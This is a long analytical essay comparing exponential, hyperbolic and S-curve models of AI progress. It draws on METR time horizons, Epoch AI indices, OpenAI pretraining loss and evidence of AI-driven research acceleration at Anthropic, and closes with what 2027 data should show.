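Even a fair comparison could not have dated the inflection point to within months. Debecker and Modis got reliable ceilings from half a curve only when each data point was accurate to better than 10%. METR's interval for the newest model in the fit ran from 81 to 411 minutes, so the true value could have been anywhere from well below the curve to twice the curve's ceiling. METR avoids fitting an S-curve partly for this reason.

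On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date, METR had already published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, well above the curve's ceiling. That estimate was too uncertain to rule out the ceiling by itself, because its interval began at 1 hour 50 minutes. The estimates for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview do rule it out, because even the low ends of their intervals, 5.3 and 8.5 hours, are above the ceiling.

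Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, which multiplies two S-curves. One represents the base model, which improves with more data and larger networks. The other represents reasoning, the ability to work through a problem before answering, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the base model and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. In this account, gains from base models were slowing just as gains from reasoning took over, and the combined growth looked like a single exponential.

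Modelling AI progress as a product of S-curves is sensible, and unlike an exponential, it predicts that growth will slow unless new factors are added. The percentage growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, and on an S-curve that rate always falls. A fixed set of S-curves multiplied together therefore can't speed up in percentage terms. The model can explain the shorter doubling times since 2023 only if a new factor entered the product, as reasoning did.

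The model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. At its inflection point, the reasoning curve has reached half its final height, so reasoning can at most double the horizon from there, and the base has little left to add. METR's long-run trend implied a horizon of about 10 hours in mid-2026, which puts the model's ceiling at roughly 20 hours, about half the length of a task that takes a working week.

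A defender could answer that another breakthrough arrived in 2026. Ge and colleagues allow for this, and say that judging whether to expect one requires knowledge of the field. But a model that can add S-curves after the fact has the same weakness as Jin and colleagues' waves of AI systems. To test it, someone would have to name the next factor, and say how to recognise it, before the new horizons are measured.

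### A default rule for trends nobody understands

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander uses the Wharton curve as his leading example of a forecast that a trend would flatten just as the forecast was made. He compares it with official projections that repeatedly showed new solar installations levelling off and United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates stabilising. He agrees that every exponential must bend eventually, and asks what to assume about when that will happen if nobody understands the process well enough to calculate it.

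Alexander's answer is Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. The reasoning is that an observer who arrives at a random moment is unlikely to have arrived just before the end. In the usual version, a trend that has lasted T years will last at least s more years with probability T/(T + s). He dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, so T is 7. The trend then has a 50% chance of lasting another seven years and a 22% chance of ending within two.

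The rule is a fair reply to anyone who says growth is about to stop only because all growth stops. It puts the burden of proof on them, and a 22% chance hardly supports a confident forecast. The rule is much weaker as a source of numbers, and Alexander himself isn't sure what the assumed probability distribution would mean for AI.

The starting date is a choice, as he also says. If the relevant trend began with the first reasoning models, it was about a year and a half old when he was writing, and the chance of its ending within two years rises from 22% to 57%. Lindy's Law also assumes that observers arrive at a random point in a trend's life, but people start asking whether a trend will last when it has become spectacular, which for some trends is near the end. In 1960 the population hyperbola had a record of almost 2,000 years. By Lindy's Law, the chance of its failing within ten years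 was half a percent, yet population growth stopped accelerating in that decade.

The rule also doesn't predict whether a trend will end by speeding up or by slowing down. The trend in METR's data may already have ended by speeding up. For a reader who knows something about what drives the trend, even an uncertain estimate of how long companies can keep adding researchers and computers is better evidence than the trend's age.

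### Equal multiples are not equal progress

In all these fits, a tenfold increase in horizon counts as the same amount of progress wherever it occurs. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length, t, makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by replacing log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible curve, requiring only that it never fall. They estimated the curve's shape from the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks.

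The curve was mostly close to a straight line but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 30 minutes was hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. The flexible curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's formula did, by all twelve of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Most of the improvement was in predictions for models of the GPT-4 generation, whose horizons lay in the flat stretch.

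Despite this, Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. They also estimated each system's ability, the α in the formula, which depends on its results on every task. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons (R² of 0.996), and closer to them than the corrected horizons were. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of general ability on these tasks, although its time labels are slightly wrong in the middle. So the flat stretch can't by itself explain why METR's doubling times have become shorter.

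Ability in this sense is logarithmic, like the Elo rating in chess, so when task length in hours grows exponentially, ability rises by a fixed number of points a year. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, concludes that claims about AI speeding up or slowing down require a scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement, and that no such scale exists. This is right about "capability" in general, but a forecaster can still predict when AI will complete a given set of week-long tasks, and that prediction can prove wrong, as the hyperbola's did.

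The task-length scale could become more misleading as horizons grow. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the nearly straight line should continue for longer tasks. Suppose that beyond 16 hours each doubling of length adds only half as much difficulty as before, perhaps because long projects consist mostly of routine work. If ability kept rising at a steady pace, the horizon would start doubling twice as fast. A forecaster might fit a hyperbola to this acceleration, even though the AI systems were improving no faster than before. If long tasks were instead unusually hard, the same steady improvement would look like an S-curve levelling off.

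Horizons also depend on the type of task. Kwa reports that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models processed screen images poorly. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the date at which software horizons reach a month does not apply to work in general.

### When the long tasks run out

METR has the fewest tasks at the top of the curve, where a hyperbola and an S-curve differ most from an exponential. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long in the original set, when the best models' horizons were in that range. Solving one or two more of them was enough to lengthen a model's horizon noticeably. The larger set of January 2026 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

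When a test is running out of hard tasks, steady progress can look like an approach to a singularity. Suppose each of those 31 tasks took 12 hours and β stayed at 0.6. A model that solved 15 of them would have a horizon of 11 hours, and one that solved 18 would have a horizon of about 17 hours. Solving 25 would give a horizon of 62 hours, and solving 28 would give 158 hours. Three more successes therefore add about 60% to the horizon in the middle of the range but multiply it by two and a half near the top. A model that solved all 31 would have no finite horizon.

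A shortage of long tasks can also make progress look like a plateau. If a few of the long tasks are faulty, so that no correct solution gets full marks, even a perfect model will fail them. These failures hold down the estimated horizon of every strong model, and successive models bunch together just below the top. METR's intervals show how uncertain the estimates for strong models are when there are few long tasks. For Opus 4.5, the top of the interval was 4.4 times the estimate on the old tasks and 2.3 times on the new ones, which had twice as many long tasks. For Opus 4.6, released a few months later, it was more than five times the estimate.

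The task lengths are also uncertain, because people completed only 5 of the 31 long tasks under METR's timing and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. An error that affects all tasks equally shifts every horizon but does not change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested many variations of this kind in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

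An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious, because it changes the slope of the fitted line. Suppose METR has the right length for 10-minute tasks but thinks that 5-hour tasks take 10 hours. A model series that went from 10 minutes to 5 hours, just under five doublings, would appear to have made almost six, so its growth would look a fifth faster. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which would cause such an error. Kwa reports a colleague's warning that wrong lengths for the long tasks could make METR misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

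Since May 2026, METR has warned that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on this set of tasks. The figure for Mythos Preview is therefore the least trustworthy of the four measurements used to compare the forecasts. It is also the one where the hyperbola with q = 3 came closest and the exponential did worst.

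## Telling a lasting acceleration from a single step: AI progress from 2024 to 2026

METR's tasks have become too easy to measure the best models, so in late 2026 the argument about acceleration moved to other indicators. These include indices that pool the results of many tests, and pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts unseen text before any further training. Most of these indicators show that AI progress sped up at some point after 2023. That alone doesn't favour a hyperbola, because progress can speed up once and then continue at the new pace.

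### Changes that look the same after a year

On a logarithmic index of AI ability, exponential growth appears as a straight line. An index that has been rising by 8 points a year might jump by 8 points at once, perhaps because a company trained one unusually large model, and then go on rising at 8 points a year. It might instead start rising by 16 points a year and stay at that rate. Or its rate might keep increasing, from 8 points a year at the start to 24 after one year and 40 after two.

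| Time since the change | Gain with a jump | Gain with a steeper trend | Gain with a rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| 1 year | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 18 months | 20 | 24 | 30 |
| 2 years | 24 | 32 | 48 |

After a year, the index has gained 16 points in every case, so anyone comparing that year with the one before can correctly report that progress has doubled. But after a single jump, growth continues at its old rate, and a steeper trend is a piecewise exponential. Only a growth rate that keeps rising supports a hyperbola, though it also supports a double exponential.

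With perfect data, two points after the change would show the new slope, and three would show whether the slope was still rising. Real scores have errors, so more points are needed. Suppose a new model arrives every three months and each score has an independent error of 2 points. One model would be enough to show a jump of 8 points. It would take at least four to show whether the index had returned to its old slope or was rising twice as fast, and at least seven, spread over a year and a half, to show that the slope was still rising. With errors of 4 points, it would take at least six models instead of four, and nine instead of seven.

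A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that a line with a free break always fits better than a line without one, because the extra parameter can absorb the last data point. Later data can show whether the break is real, but forecasters rarely wait that long. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report already mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months. This was quite speculative, since it rested on six data points, but results from later models confirmed it.

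A period of faster growth can also turn out to be a single step spread over time. Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and receives a reward for correct answers. A comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, written around the release of GPT-5, suggests that time horizons grew faster because companies were rapidly raising the scale of this training to that of pretraining. Once it had caught up, growth would return to its long-run rate, leaving time horizons less than a year ahead of the trend. The data are still consistent with this. In November 2026 the leading public models could do tasks that take a person about a working week, roughly twice the length METR's long-run trend implied. One doubling on that trend takes six or seven months, so the models were about that far ahead.

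### Epoch AI's test of four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most careful test of whether progress had sped up. It uses four measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into a single score, which is about 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 150 for GPT-5. The other three are the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

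For the mathematics index, Epoch AI estimated each model's ability θ and each question's difficulty b together. The chance of a correct answer is a logistic function of a(θ − b), where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Ability measured this way has no ceiling as long as the question set includes some that the best models still get wrong.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from a single straight line to a formula with a singularity. It compared them by hindcasting, in which it forecast six months ahead, added one data point, and repeated the process.

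Progress on ECI, time horizons and mathematics had clearly sped up compared with a single trend line from 2023 onward. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, described progress best across the three measures. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others, so the evidence pointed to both a jump and a steeper trend from late 2024.

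Several accelerating curves did about as well as the pair of lines on any single measure, and Epoch AI says it cannot pin down a growth rate. It did not test the kind of hyperbola that forecasters have fitted to time horizons. If a horizon follows A/(t₀ − t), its logarithm rises as −ln(t₀ − t), and none of the eight curves has that shape. The curve that Epoch AI calls hyperbolic applies the formula to the logarithm, so it rises far faster as t approaches t₀. The pair of lines also had an advantage that testing on later data cannot remove, because sorting the models into two groups required already knowing that reasoning models mattered.

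A single straight line fitted the WeirdML V2 data best. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and recent training has not focused on these conditions. But the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break could easily go undetected.

The exception may still matter, because all the measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics. A program can check answers in those fields, which suits them to reinforcement learning. METR's November update found weaker results elsewhere, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that ability is lower in those areas, but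 it could be rising just as fast.

### OpenAI's loss bends downward

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a data series that does not depend on the choice of test questions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the company's chief scientist argues that a model gains its intelligence mainly by learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other methods mostly put that intelligence to use. He therefore wants developers to compare models by their pretraining loss.

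Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate a model's loss. As the model reads a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the whole text. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69.

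According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI base models, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give speedups of four to ten times. METR notes that standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a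 training run, would have suggested a slowdown.

Part of the contrast may come from the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how its models split text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, a model as good as GPT-4 would have scored about 0.96 instead of 0.91. That would hide two years of progress at the old pace and make the years before 2026 look too flat, but it would not explain the fall since then. Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, although OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small.

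The more serious objection is that OpenAI was catching up. The forum writer gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, close to METR's break, it finished a model that its president described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply the delayed research and the computing power it had accumulated in a few quick steps. gw considers this the default explanation, without insisting that it is true.

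The series fits well with the idea that the steep stretch is mostly delayed progress. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2's loss was barely lower than that of GPT-4, which is almost three years older, and that the improvement began with GPT-5.3. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by an average of 0.05 to 0.06 a year. If the idea is right, the fall should slow to roughly that rate once the backlog is gone.

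Anthropic's data give the objection some support. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, includes the company's loss curve. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's curve, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling through the years when OpenAI's was almost flat. The companies measured loss on different texts, so the levels are not comparable. Still, Anthropic had no long pause and a smaller break, as one would expect from the catch-up account. But that account does not explain why Anthropic's curve would steepen at all.

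### Why a line in loss is not a growth law

It is tempting to read the sevenfold change as AI improving seven times as fast. But loss is a number that falls towards a floor, and its slope has no fixed relation to growth in anything else. A common form of scaling law is

L = E + aC^(−b).

Here L is the loss, C is effective computing power (the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods), and a and b are constants. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. If C grows exponentially, the gap between L and E shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the loss falls by less each year and METR's reference to a slowdown makes sense.

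Turning the formula round gives the growth rate of effective computing power,

growth rate of C = s / (b(L − E)),

where s is the yearly fall in loss. Take b to be 0.15, a loss of 0.76 and the recent fall of 0.156 a year. If E is 0, effective computing power is growing about fourfold a year. If E is 0.5, it is growing about 55-fold. The slope is the same in both cases, so an outsider who does not know E cannot tell a fast pace from an astonishing one.

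If loss L falls in a straight line, effective computing power C grows hyperbolically. Its growth rate goes to infinity as L approaches E. L would reach E in about 20 months if E is 0.5 and in just under five years if E is 0, so the line must bend before then. The same data look like steady progress when plotted as loss and like an approach to a singularity when plotted as effective computing power.

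Inferring ability from loss is no more reliable. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining. Kaplan stresses that the loss does not reflect it.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress is not reflected in loss. He predicted the ECI of 19 downloadable reasoning models, released over 18 months, from each model's release date and its base model's loss. Among models with equal loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, about half (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best such models improved. The result was similar whether he measured loss on code or on ordinary web text, which weakens another of Ord's objections, that OpenAI's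 newer models look better on code because they train on more of it. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

So loss can change course without a matching change in ability, and that seems to have happened, since neither ECI nor METR's own Capability Index shows a break in early 2026. In a note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, METR suggests this is because models also differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Better use of those tokens can raise test scores while loss barely moves. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from that skill in some years and mostly from better prediction in others. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so the two kinds of progress could add up to a fairly straight line.

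METR offers this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that gets less review than its reports. If it is right, progress should have sped up in early 2026 on a test that allows every model the same small number of output tokens. If progress on such a test did not speed up, something else must explain why the indices stayed on trend.

### Anthropic at about twice its old pace

The strongest claim that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark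 Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR measured this 1.9-fold acceleration on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI.

Readers cannot check that last figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but it says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides are very uncertain how to put it together. One Anthropic researcher favours an explanation based on a factor other than AI, but that factor is redacted in the report.

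The published index scores fit more than one pattern. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before, fits quite well. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old pace. That would mean the rate is rising, but the errors are large, and dprkay grants that the true scores might lie on a single line or a smooth curve.

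Cotra, who did not take part in METR's study, estimates how much help researchers would need to produce this acceleration in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress also depends on computing power for training, whose growth has not sped up, so methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both experiments and research labour. If the two count equally and experiments have not sped up, labour must have grown by the square of that increase, or four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

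Cotra's argument also implies that, if AI caused the speed-up, its contribution must keep growing just to hold progress at twice the old rate, because ideas get harder to find and Anthropic cannot hire people much faster than it used to. A steady trend at the new pace would then be evidence that the feedback loop exists but is only strong enough for exponential growth. Cotra expects the gains to compound instead, and her naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

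Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. He splits the loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. METR's findings raise his estimate of the first link considerably. He finds them less informative about the second, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. He considers the evidence a moderate reason to expect accelerating progress and says it "could still go either way".

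### A forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, went further. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which puts the world five months ahead of the scenario. Its forecasters all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. By this they mean a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

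| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of AI's help exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research gain from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

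Most of these dates do not depend on hyperbolic growth. The methods based on research judgement, staff reports and the share of automated tasks all leave out any further speed-up from automation. They reach 2027 or 2028 because the recent pace is fast and the forecasters place the threshold fairly close. If the dates prove right, they will show that the forecasters judged the pace and the threshold well, but provide little evidence about the growth law.

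The earliest date comes from the method with the weakest support. Less than three months before, the probability of a 1.7-times acceleration by November 2026 was under 4% even in the group's most aggressive forecast. Keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate therefore relies on a small, extreme set of runs from a model that got something wrong, and Lifland and colleagues say they don't yet know what. When they also require an acceleration of only 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moves later.

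Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasting, scored a set of earlier predictions and found that most had put progress later than it came. That is some reason to widen a forecast towards earlier dates. But forecasters can make this error because growth is hyperbolic, because the trend steepened once, or because they started from too low an estimate, so the result does not favour one curve over another.

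### One speed-up for each company

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024, reads the same history as two separate steps. The best ECI score in the industry began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Scores for each company show that only OpenAI had sped up. Its models overtook the others, so for a while its scores set the industry trend. Anthropic's scores rose at a roughly steady rate until late 2025, when they underwent a very similar change. The rate about doubled and then stayed roughly steady.

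OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace once. If AI were driving a compounding acceleration, the frontier might by now be moving four times as fast as before 2024. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speed-up couldn't have come from the same switch to large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning that OpenAI had made a year earlier. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because the agents of the time weren't good enough to have caused it.

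This explanation needs no new cause, and anyone can check it against public scores. But it leaves unclear why a method that helped OpenAI at once took a year to improve Anthropic's results, especially since other developers had reasoning models well before late 2025. METR also had access to evidence that nostalgebraist did not, and still judged AI to be the main reason that progress remains fast. If both are partly right, reinforcement learning started Anthropic's acceleration and AI help is now sustaining it.

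### Tasks finished and progress made

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan raises a different doubt, arguing that automating tasks inside the companies need not make progress faster. The scarcest resource limits the speed of research, so if AI writes code in minutes but results still have to wait for experiments, writing code faster mostly adds to the experiments waiting to be run.

OpenAI's internal figures show a similar pattern. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, notes that researchers' use of AI tokens had risen by about 900% since July and code per contributor had grown about eightfold, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had doubled Anthropic's pace, we would expect a clear effect at OpenAI too. The flat number of experiments suggests that tokens and lines of code are measures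 of activity, as patents were. It does not prove that progress is flat, because AI may help researchers choose better experiments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that AI completes with 80% success on tests with the length it completes at the same rate in real work at OpenAI and Google. For the same models, time horizons inferred from ECI are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of 1 September 2026, the inferred horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

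This is good evidence against taking "26.7 hours" as the length of office task a model can do. It is weaker evidence about acceleration, because a series that is always 33 times too high still has the right growth rate. Naam's evidence on the growth law is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the test-based forecasts predict. But four months is a short period, and the 80% figure is fragile. If a fifth of the tasks that employees hand over are impossible or badly described, no model can reach 80% at any length. People also give harder work to better models, which would hold the internal horizon down while ability rose.

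### What 2027 should show

The competing accounts predict different scores for Anthropic's next models. Its AECI has been rising by about 29 points a year, and a 1.9-fold acceleration implies an earlier pace of about 15. In a forum thread, Seth Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, picked out the newest figure from Kaplan's article, 186.3 for an internal model, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best public one. A commenter replied that this was on trend. Starting from 186.3 in early December 2026, the patterns lead to these scores:

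| What happens to the pace | Gain in 2027 | Score in December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls back to its old level | 15 | about 202 |
| Stays at its new level | 29 | about 215 |
| Doubles again during the year | 42 | about 228 |

A fall back to the old pace would mean that the speed-up of 2026 was a jump spread over a year. nostalgebraist's account best fits a steady pace, while Cotra's compounding gains require the pace to rise. By June 2027, the steady and rising paces would differ by only about 3 points, so one impressive model next spring could not show which was correct. The comparison also works only if Anthropic keeps publishing its internal models' scores and does not change the tests behind the index.

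We should be able to tell sooner from OpenAI's loss. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. At the pace since February, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months. If gw is right and the backlog is running out, the same fall would take a year or slightly longer, at the average pace since GPT-3.5.

The AI Futures Project's forecast can be checked when its date arrives, but few outsiders could tell whether a company would rather do without its human researchers. A better early sign is whether METR, or another group with similar access, finds in the first half of 2027 that the acceleration due to AI has grown well beyond 1.7 times. If Narayanan is right, AI will take over more research tasks while the pace of new models hardly changes. If Naam is right, OpenAI's next internal figures will fall further behind the test-based horizons. He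 would be wrong about the growth rate if the internal and test-based horizons rose by the same percentage, even if the internal one were still under an hour.
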